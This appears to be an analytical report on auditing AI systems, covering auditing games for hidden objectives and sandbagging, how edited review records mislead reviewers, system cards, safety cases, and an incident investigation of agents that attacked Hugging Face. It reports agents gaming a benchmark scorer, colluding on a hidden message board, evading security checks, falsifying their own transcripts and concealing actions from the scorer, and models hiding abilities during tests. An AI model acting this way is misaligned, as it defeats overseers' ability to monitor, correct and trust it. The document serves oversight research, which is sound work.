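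None of the three tasks measures what logs or internal documents add. Goyal, Cen and Ho say that their method could include deployment logs, training data and the length of an audit, but they haven't tried this. A reviewer therefore can't use their curves to work out how many extra queries, if any, would make up for a missing log.

The tests of fairness and substitution also used toy classifiers, which are a poor guide to large language models. Every score is a lower bound, because a better method might get more out of the same resources, so where extra access seems to add nothing, the probe may just have used it poorly.

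### Auditing games with human teams

A probe learns from examples already labelled as lies or honest replies. Reviewers of a new model have no such labels and may not know what kind of problem to look for. Auditing games resemble that situation more closely.

The best-known experiment is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues. They trained a model to pursue reward hacking as an objective, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring to get high scores in training instead of doing the task as intended. They then trained it to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. Goyal, Cen and Ho report that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query it through an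 interface failed.

This game, which people often cite as evidence for white-box access, doesn't isolate the effect of that access. A team that has both the weights and the training data may owe its success to either, and training data is outside-the-box access. One team's failure is also weak evidence that queries alone can't find such an objective, because different people might have asked better questions.

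The game had no benign models either, so it couldn't measure false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included some. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. A red team prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three benign ones that could have odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. A blue team of three or four people had to identify which models were sandbagging.

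The blue team spent 160 person-hours with transcripts, prompts and the models' activations, and classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly classified all three benign models as sandbaggers. With 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models, it got two right, slightly worse than guessing. Prompting and reading transcripts misled the team most. Probes on the activations gave better evidence, but the odd habits also triggered them.

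Training was the most useful form of access. After a single correct demonstration of the test task, every sandbagging model performed at its full ability. Some benign models also improved, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. A reviewer who wants to know what a model can do may not need to know whether it was sandbagging, because training brings out the ability either way. Taylor and colleagues caution that a model that sandbags for its own reasons might resist training better than models trained to sandbag for a game. They could not estimate detection rates because they had only one blue team and ten models, including those in an easier trial round.

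### Agents as investigators

Human teams are expensive and can play a given game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent and gave it 56 models to investigate, covering 14 planted behaviours. Some were easy to notice, such as constant flattery, while others appeared only in certain settings, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Training had discouraged all the models from disclosing their planted behaviours.

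The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in each test it received one additional tool. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses about the hidden behaviour was right. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6 and 58.0 percent, and none of them used the model's internal values. They prompted the model in unusual ways, such as writing the first words of its reply or having it write the user's next message.

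That second technique exposed a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When the model had to write messages as a user, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model treated people from different companies, and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find this behaviour.

White-box tools helped on the models that were easiest to audit, raising the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with stronger training against confession, they made the agent slightly worse on average. Some tools produced so many false leads that the agent neglected questions it would otherwise have asked. In other cases, the agent had good evidence but failed to interpret it. For example, one tool showed that a model was responding to features of competitive programming problems,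 but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed that the model was faking solutions to pass tests.

The advantage of black-box over white-box tools in this comparison depended on how the tools were set up. The same prompting techniques did no better than chat when the agent had to write every prompt itself. They worked when a second AI model wrote many varied prompts, ran them all and returned the results. In Goyal, Cen and Ho's terms, the best tools had more data and compute. They also needed control over the prompt's layout, which an ordinary chat window doesn't offer.

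Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, made a tighter comparison by giving every reviewer the same queries. They trained 720 copies of a small language model (about two billion parameters) to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule, such as violating a policy when oversight is low and logging is off. Some copies also learned to explain the rule truthfully, others learned to explain it falsely, and the rest had no training in explanation. Each reviewer, an AI agent, saw ten of a copy's decisions, sometimes with the output of one extra tool, and had to predict the copy's other decisions.

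Asking the model to explain itself worked best when its explanations were truthful, with the agent predicting 81.8 percent of decisions correctly. When the explanations were false, accuracy was 73.1 percent, below the 75.0 percent the agent reached from the ten decisions alone. The best white-box tool, which uses gradients to estimate how much each part of the input affects the decision, reached 78.7 percent when the model gave false explanations and 79.7 percent when it had no training in explanation. The other white-box tools stayed within about one or two percentage points of the agent with no extra tool. They mostly detected which facts were in the input, whether or not the decision depended on them.

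Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any such tool can add:

0 ≤ gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Here W is the tool's output, D the queries and answers the reviewer already has, V the model's explanation, and Y the model's answer to a new input X. The gain is the increase in the best achievable accuracy. I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information W adds about Y once D, V and X are known. If the queries and the explanation are enough to predict the model's answers, I is zero and looking inside the model adds nothing.

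In this experiment too, access helped less when more data was available. With three sample decisions, the gradient tool led by about 10 points when the model gave a false explanation or had not been trained to give explanations. The lead fell to roughly 4 to 5 points with ten decisions and kept shrinking as more were added.

### Where the findings conflict

*Pando* and *AuditBench* conflict less than their headline findings suggest. Both found little general benefit from two popular white-box tools, the logit lens (which shows what a model would output if its computation stopped partway through) and sparse autoencoders (which break activations into features people can interpret). *AuditBench* didn't test the gradient methods that worked in *Pando*.

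The evidence on activation oracles is more mixed. These are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They were among the better white-box tools in *AuditBench*. On one task in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), an oracle matched a black-box method when given activations from about 20 tokens and beat it when given 50. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that these oracles have not clearly helped AI agents with investigations. A tool can do well on a fixed test and still be of little use to an investigator who doesn't know what to ask it.

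This also helps explain why hidden layers seemed valuable in the lie-detection experiment but disappointing when agents used them. Goyal, Cen and Ho gave their probes labelled examples of the kind of lie the probes had to find, and the probes did badly when the labels no longer matched the lies. The agents in *AuditBench* had to come up with the right suspicion themselves. Reviewers might therefore get more from white-box access late in an investigation, when they have a specific suspicion to test.

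In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), black-box methods failed to detect a planted loyalty until auditors knew whom it served. This is the hardest result to reconcile with *AuditBench*, which also has a planted loyalty. But the *AuditBench* models show most of their behaviours often enough that many varied prompts have a fair chance of triggering one. A developer can reasonably offer extra queries instead of internal access if the reviewer is looking for a common habit such as flattery. A reviewer looking for a loyalty that shows only in rare circumstances could use up all the extra queries without seeing it.

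## How a review package is made and what each step removes

None of these experiments measured what a reviewer loses by receiving an edited set of records instead of the logs, but much of that loss is simple enough to work out without an experiment. To turn logs into a review package, a developer selects some records, summarises what they show, masks or paraphrases sensitive details, and aggregates many events into a count or an average. There are good reasons for each step, but each makes some questions impossible to answer.

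### Selection

Selection reduces the records within the agreed scope to a subset. Developers can't avoid it, because nobody can read every transcript from thousands of agents. It also keeps unrelated research and users' conversations away from the reviewer.

Suppose a developer logs 10,000 agent runs in a month, and 200 of them contain an unauthorised action, though nobody knows that number yet. The developer's staff search the logs for a few keywords and find 80 runs, of which 60 contain an unauthorised action.

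| | Unauthorised action | No unauthorised action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search returned | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Search did not return | 140 | 9,780 | 9,920 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The reviewer sees only the top row. From those 80 runs, they can calculate the search's precision, the share of its results that are real cases, which is 60/80, or 75 percent. They can't calculate its coverage, the share of all real cases that it found, because they never receive the runs containing the other 140 real cases. The coverage is 60/200, or 30 percent, but a reviewer who knows only that three quarters of the results are real could easily conclude that the search worked well.

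The reviewer can report at least 60 cases, but not a rate. Even if the developer tells them the total, the 9,920 unread runs leave the rate anywhere between 0.6 and 99.8 percent. Without the selection rule, they can't guess what the search probably missed. If they knew the search term was "exploit", they could ask about agents that did the same thing without using the word.

A low-effort remedy is to read a random sample of the runs that the search did not return. In this example, a sample of 300 would contain about four cases on average, enough to show that the search had missed a lot.

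The reviewer could also ignore the search and draw 300 runs at random from all 10,000. They would expect to find about six cases. Finding six would give an estimated rate of 2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 4.3 percent. If they found none, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate would be about 1 percent. A common shortcut for this bound is 3 divided by the sample size.

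Random samples are bad at finding rare events. Suppose that only 3 of the 10,000 runs contain something much more serious, such as an agent copying a model's weights to an outside server. The chance that a random sample of 300 misses all three is

(9,700/10,000) × (9,699/9,999) × (9,698/9,998) ≈ 0.91

The reviewer would have to draw about 6,300 runs for a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of the three. A keyword search might find all three in seconds, if the logs contain the expected words. A reviewer should start with a search to find out whether something ever happened, but needs a random sample to estimate how common it is.

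Searches also get better as investigators learn what to look for. In its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI describes reviewing chains of thought from millions of past training and testing runs to study misaligned behaviour. It says hindsight had improved the recall, or coverage, of these reviews. It gives no figure for recall, so readers can't estimate the total number of cases from the number it found.

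### Summary

A summary turns records into a short prose account. An official deciding whether to approve a product can read two pages but not 80 transcripts. But very different logs can produce the same summary. Both invented logs below fit the line "There were four requests to an outside file host during the coding evaluation, one of which succeeded."

| Request | Log A | Log B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:09:12, agent A17, blocked | 02:17:41, agent A17, succeeded |
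| 2 | 02:12:40, agent A17, blocked | 02:31:05, agent A22, blocked |
| 3 | 02:15:03, agent A17, blocked | 02:44:50, agent A31, blocked |
| 4 | 02:17:41, agent A17, succeeded | 03:02:19, agent A08, blocked |

In log A, one agent kept trying after three refusals until it got through, which suggests a persistent agent and a network control that it can get around. In log B, four agents tried once each and the network blocked all but the first, which suggests a habit that several agents share, and perhaps a gap in the network that somebody closed after 02:17. These problems need different fixes, and a reviewer with only the summary can't tell which one the developer has.

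A longer summary could distinguish between these two logs, but other pairs of different logs would still match the same summary. The person writing it, who usually works for the developer, has to choose which details to include before knowing what the reviewer will ask.

### Masking and paraphrase

Masking deletes or replaces particular details and leaves the rest of the record unchanged. Paraphrasing rewrites text in other words. Both let a developer share records that it would otherwise have to withhold because they contain a user's name, a working password or instructions for an attack.

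What a reviewer loses depends on which details are removed. Without the times, a reader of log A can't tell whether A17 got through on the first attempt or after three refusals, unless the rows are in order. Without the agents' names, a reader can't tell one persistent agent from four that each tried once. Names also let a reviewer match records from different systems, such as A17's network requests and its chain of thought, but only if each agent has a stable identifier, a name that stays the same in every system.

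Published test results have the same problem. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a database of about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. Different sources may list the same model as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4", so the researchers had to match such names to stable identifiers before they could compare scores.

If developers replace a name with the same code throughout, readers can often still connect the records that mention it. In its incident report, OpenAI calls one affected company "Organization 1", so readers can follow how agents used an account on that company's service from 9 to 13 July without learning which company it was. OpenAI doesn't give its agents codes like this. It writes that "an internal-only research agent" found 14 users' credentials on 10 July, and uses the same phrase for an agent that got a Hugging Face server to reveal the server's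 credentials the next day. Readers can't tell whether this was one agent or two.

Consistent codes carry some risk for users, because the more records a code links, the easier it is to identify the person. This risk to users is little reason to leave agents without codes.

Paraphrase does the most damage to a chain of thought. "The agent considered looking for reference material online" could fairly paraphrase either "the rules forbid outside hosts, but nobody checks" or "nobody has told me whether downloads are allowed". A reviewer who sees only the paraphrase can't tell whether A17 fetched the file believing it was against the rules or not knowing whether it was allowed.

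OpenAI quotes one agent's message as "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The filename is masked, but readers can still see that the agent was asking others for a file. Elsewhere, OpenAI shows how agents traded answers by giving an example that it calls hypothetical but typical of what it saw. The example makes the behaviour easier to understand, but it isn't evidence, and readers can't check how typical it is.

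### Aggregation

Aggregation replaces many records with a count, a rate or an average. It protects users well because a total usually reveals little about any one person. It's also the only practical way to see a trend across millions of runs.

Reporting only an overall rate hides how the records differ from one another. Suppose 10,000 runs covered ten tasks, with 1,000 runs each, and produced 200 unauthorised actions. The overall rate is 2 percent whether each task produced 20 of them or one task produced all 200. If they all came from one task, the developer may only need to repair that task.

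Percentages without counts hide more. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the cybersecurity test that its agents were taking. It adds that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the agents' improvised message board were among those 198. If the 93 percent counts each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

(0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700) ≈ 47

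But OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks the agents discussed. The 93 percent could be 14 out of 15 or 186 out of 200. If it was 14 out of 15, the comparison depends on a single solved task, and one more would have halved the ratio. Readers also can't tell whether a task that 50 agents discussed counts once or 50 times.

Reuel and colleagues want readers to be able to trace every headline score to the measurement behind it. In one of their examples, a GPT-5 score of 0.994 "on MATH" is the model's accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, a version of that benchmark, as reported by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis.

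### System cards

A system card describes a model's tests and safeguards, and the developer usually publishes it when releasing the model. The overview of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI repeats this result in the same words on a shorter web page about Astra's safety.

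A reader can't recompute the ratio or judge how reliable it is from that sentence alone. Suppose the counts were 10 and 20, and the flags were independent. If both models were equally likely to misbehave, a gap at least that large would still appear by chance about one time in ten. With counts of 1,000 and 2,000, chance would not be a plausible explanation.

The ratio also depends on how much misbehaviour goes unflagged. OpenAI reports in the same overview that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. If the flags came from a monitor that reads the chain of thought, part of the drop could come from the monitor failing to flag more of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's.

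OpenAI says more in the card about how it selected some of its tests. It built one set of safety benchmarks around conversations that its existing models had not handled well, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. It also tested Astra on prompts designed to defeat earlier models' safety training, and notes that those models should be expected to score lower. Readers can therefore tell that part of Astra's lead comes from the choice of prompts.

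Outsiders can run their own tests on the released model, but they can't easily reproduce OpenAI's conditions because OpenAI ran its main safety benchmarks without the additional safeguards that surround the model in public use. Readers also can't find every mistake by checking the arithmetic. On 22 September, for example, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, because it had misconfigured the original runs.

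A developer may publish plenty of numbers in a card without explaining how it got from them to a verdict. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a review of the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that readers could not tell what result on the biology tests would have crossed the company's threshold. No plan that test participants produced with the model's help scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but readers don't know whether a 5 would have crossed the threshold.

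Mowshowitz also disputed Anthropic's decision on automated AI research. Anthropic had written in the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5 that its internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development, and it reached a similarly reassuring conclusion about Mythos 5.2. But in a November report published days before that card, METR had estimated the speed-up inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. METR's estimate was for a different internal model, though Mowshowitz considers the two models reasonably close in capability. Readers can see the tension between the two conclusions but would need Anthropic's internal measures to resolve it.

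### A developer's incident report

After an incident, a developer may publish its own reconstruction of what happened. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack ends with a table of key events, timed to the minute. The table preserves the order of these events and lets readers calculate the intervals between them. For example, agents first obtained confidential data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July, and the alert that started OpenAI's response came more than eight days later, at 12:03 on 19 July. But OpenAI chose which events to include, so readers can't use the table to count how often anything happened.

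| OpenAI's statement | Can an outsider recompute it? |
|---|---|
| 22 percent of the test's tasks were unsolved | Yes, from 198 and 898 |
| Agents went from running code on one Hugging Face worker to high-level access across several server clusters in under 13 hours | Partly. The event table puts the start at 16:07 on 11 July, but OpenAI places the end only "early" on 12 July |
| Production settings can cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold | No. OpenAI gives neither the rate before nor the rate after |
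| An automated reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested | No. OpenAI doesn't list the runs or the actions |
| Probing of off-limits infrastructure increased during training | No. A chart shows the rate over "some part of training", without the underlying runs |
| Current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach | No. A reviewer would need the monitor and the transcripts |

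The 100-fold claim does not show how common the tendency remains, because a fall from 50 percent would leave it at 0.5 percent, while a fall from 1 percent would leave it at 0.01 percent. OpenAI makes the claim once about ChatGPT's settings and once about those of Codex, its coding tool. It calls the experiments preliminary and writes only that the tendency "can" fall this much, which may describe the best result rather than the typical one.

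Readers can check some of the report against outside sources. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, five days before OpenAI announced its part in it. OpenAI also identifies two of the flaws its agents exploited by their CVE numbers, which refer to entries in a public catalogue of software flaws. JFrog, whose software gave the agents a way out of the test environment, worked with OpenAI to reproduce the flaws in that software.

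Outside sources are less useful for checking OpenAI's claims that something did not happen. OpenAI writes that one agent replaced a trusted software image with its own, and says it found no evidence that any other job had used the replacement. Readers can't judge that finding without knowing what OpenAI searched.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Each main claim rests on narrower claims, and those rest on evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with redactions, takes this form. Its misalignment section has eight numbered claims, so a reader can see which step of the argument a redaction affects.

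One of these claims is that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to Anthropic is "very unlikely". As evidence, Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately adversarial training, how it trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment.

Outsiders can examine whether "very unlikely" follows from the four narrower claims, though they can't recompute it. Anthropic rates two of those claims "unlikely" and the other two "somewhat unlikely", so it is more confident in the conclusion than in any claim supporting it. That can be sound, because two independent pieces of evidence that each cut the odds of hidden misalignment to a fifth of their previous value would together cut them to a twenty-fifth. But if both pieces depend on the same tests, together they may cut the odds to little less than a fifth. Anthropic's experience with earlier models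 presumably includes testing them, so a flaw in its methods could weaken both the evidence from that experience and the tests of the current models.

Anthropic's September card for Opus 5.5 and its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 both cite the August report for their rating of misalignment risk. Because all three documents rely on the same assessment, their agreement doesn't independently confirm it.

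### When a summary is enough

Most readers don't want the logs. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with ten experts, some of whom described policymakers as short of time and likely to read evaluation reports only at a high level. Reuel and colleagues interviewed policy specialists, who all said that policymakers need clear takeaways. The team's website therefore opens in a summary mode, where missing test settings appear as the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." This kind of summary is useful because it tells readers with no technical training that something is missing.

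A summary can also be enough evidence for a narrow claim. OpenAI's admission that its agents broke into Hugging Face is enough to establish that they did, especially alongside Hugging Face's own disclosure. A regulator who wants to know whether a developer tested for a particular danger before release may need only the test's name and date, and someone to confirm them. If the records are users' conversations, a count may be all that most outsiders should see.

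Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies publish a summarised or redacted report while the company's board, executives and sometimes regulators receive the full one. They also propose using AI to summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share directly. If the reviewer chose the questions and controlled the AI, the developer's staff would no longer decide which details to include.

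### Audit cards

Readers can get much more from a summary if they know how the reviewer reached the result. Staufer and colleagues propose that reviewers report this in an audit card, either as a separate document or as part of the main report. The card covers who the reviewers are, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who checked their work. It also gives the reviewers' assumptions, the reasons for their choices, and the limits of their findings.

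Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on leading models, published between 2023 and 2025, from 0 to 2 on each of these points. The average was 1.25 for what the reviewers evaluated, but 0.35 for their access and resources and 0.15 for how they were chosen and paid. Only seven reports gave any information on access and resources, and none scored 2. Three gave details of selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, mostly about people hired to provide a human baseline rather than the reviewers. No report specified what would make its findings obsolete.

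These scores measure disclosure rather than quality, so a report could get full marks for review by explaining why nobody had reviewed it. Staufer and colleagues examined 21 laws, standards and company policies, and only two called for disclosure of reviewers' access and resources.

Basic test settings are often missing too. In the database that Reuel and colleagues studied, 96.5 percent of results lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test, such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. For the 180 combinations of model and test where both the developer and an outside party had reported results, the outside parties supplied an average of 16.6 percent of the basic settings and the developers supplied none. Some settings may appear in documents that the database doesn't capture, but readers who rely on the usual collections of scores won't see them.

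Comparing sources rarely helps, because 98.2 percent of the combinations had results from only one party. In 94 of the 181 groups with scores from more than one organisation, the scores differed by more than a 5 percent threshold. Some of those differences may be due to chance, which the threshold does not account for.

Staufer and colleagues designed their card mainly for tests of models, so a reviewer of logs should also state the selection rule, how many records were searched, which fields the developer masked and who wrote any summaries. For the 10,000 runs, the entry could be as short as "We read 80 runs that the developer found by searching 10,000 for five keywords. We do not know how many cases the search missed." This reveals nothing confidential and would stop readers from mistaking 60 cases for the total. *Position* (2026), a paper on testing generative models for fairness, similarly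 argues that developers can keep data private if they document the test protocol, the access restrictions and the remaining uncertainty well enough for auditors to judge how much confidence a claim deserves.

Audit cards take time to write, and Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that this could be hard on small organisations and urgent reviews. They also accept that the information in a card is difficult to verify, and note that other fields deal with fraud through formal scrutiny and occasional legal action. But an honest reviewer can still produce an incorrect card. If the developer had logged 12,000 runs and left 2,000 out of the search, the reviewer would write 10,000 on the card.

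## The Hugging Face investigation: what changed as reviewers saw more records

Reviewers seldom find out how much an incomplete set of records misled them, because they seldom see the rest. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack did find out, because they worked with a much larger set of records on their last visit to OpenAI than on their first. The investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, made three visits in the summer of 2026. They estimated how much of the attack each set of records covered and described how their understanding changed.

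### The incident

In July, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit one specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs are impossible to exploit in the specified way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but on 8 July some began leaving each other messages in an internal store of software packages, and about 1,200 eventually did so. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, mostly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 95 percent of the agents involved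 ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls HPIM, for "highly-persistent internal model", and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

| Stage | Transcripts | Message board entries | How OpenAI selected the transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First visit (29–31 July), at the start | About 80 | About 150,000, reconstructed | Signs of the intrusion |
| First visit, by the end | About 285 | About 1.2 million | Signs of the intrusion |
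| Second visit (5–6 August) | The same 285 | The same | The same |
| Third visit (15–16 August) | About 1,300 | The same | Adds ExploitGym runs from 7 to 13 July whose transcripts mention the board |

OpenAI had planned only the first visit. The investigators asked for more records while they were there, and the full copy of the board arrived late on the last day. The increase in material was smaller than the increase in entries, because most entries were fragments of files that agents had split into hundreds or thousands of pieces. The 1.2 million entries contained about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, plus some entries that the investigators could not classify.

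The reviewers sent OpenAI a draft on 1 August saying that they could not reach confident conclusions because they did not know how OpenAI had built the datasets or what was missing. Two days later they proposed a broader set of records that would resolve these problems, but offered to go ahead without it if their report described the gaps. OpenAI accepted that offer, saying that it would need substantial extra time to reconstruct everything they had asked for.

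On the second visit, OpenAI explained that it had found the 285 transcripts by searching for signs that included mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems, the vulnerabilities agents had used, and the message board. On the third visit, a search for mentions of the board alone returned 1,196 transcripts. The first search must therefore have been narrower in some other way, perhaps because it covered fewer runs or required several signs at once.

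The later search returned every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July, for either of the two models, that contained the board's location followed by "zz", the letters that agents put at the start of their messages. It found 1,074 transcripts from HPIM and 122 from Sol. About 180 of these were already among the 285, so the two sets together contain roughly 1,300 different transcripts.

### How much of the attack was missing

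The investigators could check the transcripts against the board, because the transcript of any agent that posted a message should contain the step that posted it. On the second visit they drew 100 messages from the board at random and found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. They could trace only 3 of those 15 to an agent whose transcript was among the 285.

That suggests a coverage of 20 percent, but 15 messages is a tiny sample. The upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval is the true share p at which a result of 3 or fewer would turn up only 2.5 percent of the time:

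Σ (k = 0 to 3) C(15, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹⁵⁻ᵏ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.48

The same calculation for 3 or more gives a lower end of about 0.04. The investigators might have seen anywhere from almost none of the attack to nearly half of it.

| Transcripts searched | Messages in the sample | Traced | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 285, by the investigators | 15 about the attack | 3 (20 percent) | 4 to 48 percent |
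| 285, by OpenAI in more detail | The same 15 | 6 (40 percent) | 16 to 68 percent |
| 285, by OpenAI | About 300 about the attack | 25 percent | 20 to 30 percent |
| About 1,300, by the investigators | 100 on any subject | 93 | 86 to 97 percent |

OpenAI's second look at the 15 messages revealed a different kind of error. The number of messages it traced doubled, even though the messages and transcripts were the same, so the first search had missed at least three that could be traced. A larger sample doesn't correct this kind of error. OpenAI then drew 2,000 messages, kept the roughly 300 that were very clearly about the attack, and traced 25 percent of them. It estimated the real figure at roughly 30 percent because this search would also have missed some.

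The larger sample showed that the transcripts lacked the agents that wrote about 70 percent of the messages about the intrusion, even though OpenAI had selected the transcripts for signs of it. This ruled out the possibility that they held about half of the attack. Any one agent, however important, could easily have been missing. OpenAI sent the investigators this result on 12 August and invited them to return and examine a more complete set. Their draft of 7 August had warned that they might be missing important events. OpenAI may have preferred supplying the records to seeing that warning published, but its motives are not public.

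On the third visit, the investigators traced 100 new messages, this time on any subject. They matched 93 to the exact steps that produced them. Six more appeared to come from agents in the dataset, although the steps that produced them were missing, and one remained unexplained. The investigators concluded that agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95 percent of the activity on the board. That is a fair best estimate, but the sample alone doesn't quite prove it, because the 95 percent confidence interval for 99 out of 100 starts just below 95 percent.

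An agent's transcript did not always include everything the agent did. Many transcripts stopped early or had gaps where the system had reset the agent's container (its closed working environment) and wiped its recent history. The investigators therefore gave a lower estimate, a bit over 90 percent, for the share of board activity that their records captured.

All these figures measure coverage of the board. OpenAI estimated that the board carried at least 95 percent of the agents' unauthorised communication through the package store. This estimate fits what the investigators saw, though they did not examine it carefully. Agents also swapped files on outside services. Both the search that built the dataset and the test of its completeness would have missed an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board.

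OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, but the investigators received transcripts only for those that had used the board or shown signs of the intrusion. From these transcripts, they can tell that about 700 of roughly 1,200 board users joined the attack, but not how often an agent given an ExploitGym task seeks others to conspire with.

### Findings that changed

After the second visit, the investigators had sorted the board's messages into basic types and traced how the agents' coordination had developed, but they were still very unsure how sophisticated it was. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, later wrote on X that their understanding of what had happened and what the agents were collectively trying to achieve "shifted greatly" on the third visit.

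The clearest example is the word PHASEONE, which kept appearing in messages and in agents' reasoning. The investigators took it for a phase of one of the agents' joint projects until their third visit, when they learned that it was an agent's name. The agent that founded the board had called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. About ten hours later, a second agent with the same task arrived and took a similar name, which the published report gives as PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI had part of the name removed. Most uses of the word referred to this second agent.

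Mistaking PHASEONE[big] for a stage in a plan hid the board's most important organiser. A reader who made this mistake would see many agents working on similar things but not that one of them was handing out the jobs. PHASEONE[big] divided the work of fooling the scorer into several lines of research and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. While it was active, it sent about 10 percent of all assignments on the board. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that originated with it, sometimes through several intermediaries.

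Agents wrote their messages as long strings of capital letters and abbreviations joined by underscores, which were hard to understand on their own. Once the investigators had a transcript for nearly every author and reader, they could look up an agent's reasoning when it posted a message and what another agent did after reading it. That let them sort the messages by project and put the projects in order. They had had the complete board since 31 July, but they could not do this without the transcripts.

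On the third visit, the reviewers also discovered that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. An earlier search for deception had missed this. A new search found clear evidence in 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the set. All of the falsifications appeared to be small tests. Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) dates the discovery to the second-to-last day of the investigation.

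Cotra lists five things she had wrong at first: the number of agents, the amount of illicit messaging, the agents' goal, their willingness to sacrifice their own tasks for others, and their efforts to manipulate logs. She had expected a few agents that had broken out separately. Like many journalists, she had also assumed that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their tasks. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* acknowledges that the publication had repeated this error since the attack became public.

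Not every change came from the extra transcripts. By then the investigators also had more time, better tools and more computing power, and they had learned what to search for. OpenAI raised their limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 180 million on the second and 400 million on the third, and the investigators used about $400,000 of free credits in total. Nobody reran the final analysis on the 285 transcripts alone, so the effect of the additional records by themselves is unknown. The investigators may have had some of the falsified transcripts since July.

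The fuller set of records strengthened the claims about how often something happened and about what did not happen. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent joined it. That percentage would have meant little if the transcripts had been chosen for signs of the attack. The investigators also looked for agents that tried to warn a human. They found none, though between three and six briefly considered it. A search of the first 285 transcripts could also have found none while missing most of the agents involved.

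The investigators eventually ran twelve searches across all 1,300 transcripts, each for a different behaviour, but did not have time to read much of the analysis from three of them. One of those three was for agents evading security checks, so the published report relies on examples from the 285 for that subject. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the project a "slop-vestigation" because AI had to do so much of the reading.

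### What stayed closed

OpenAI widened the records but not the questions. It had agreed to seven with METR and Redwood on 29 July, and the investigators gave what they called preliminary answers:

| Agreed question | Answer in brief |
|---|---|
| Which models were involved, and what were they for? | Almost entirely HPIM, a research model not intended for release, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on public sale |
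| What instructions did the agents have? | ExploitGym tasks, with a clear rule to use only the specified flaw; later, requests from other agents |
| What was the sequence of key actions? | The board began on 8 July, the attack on 11 July; most runs ended on 12 July |
| How did the agents reason? | They recognised that the attack was out of bounds, and joined to learn about the scorer and help their "peers" |
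| Did they try to conceal their actions? | Yes, mainly from the automated scorer and only rarely from people |
| Did they collaborate? | Yes, on a large scale and with organised projects |
| Did the benchmark contribute? | Yes; impossible tasks pushed agents to look widely for ways to cheat |

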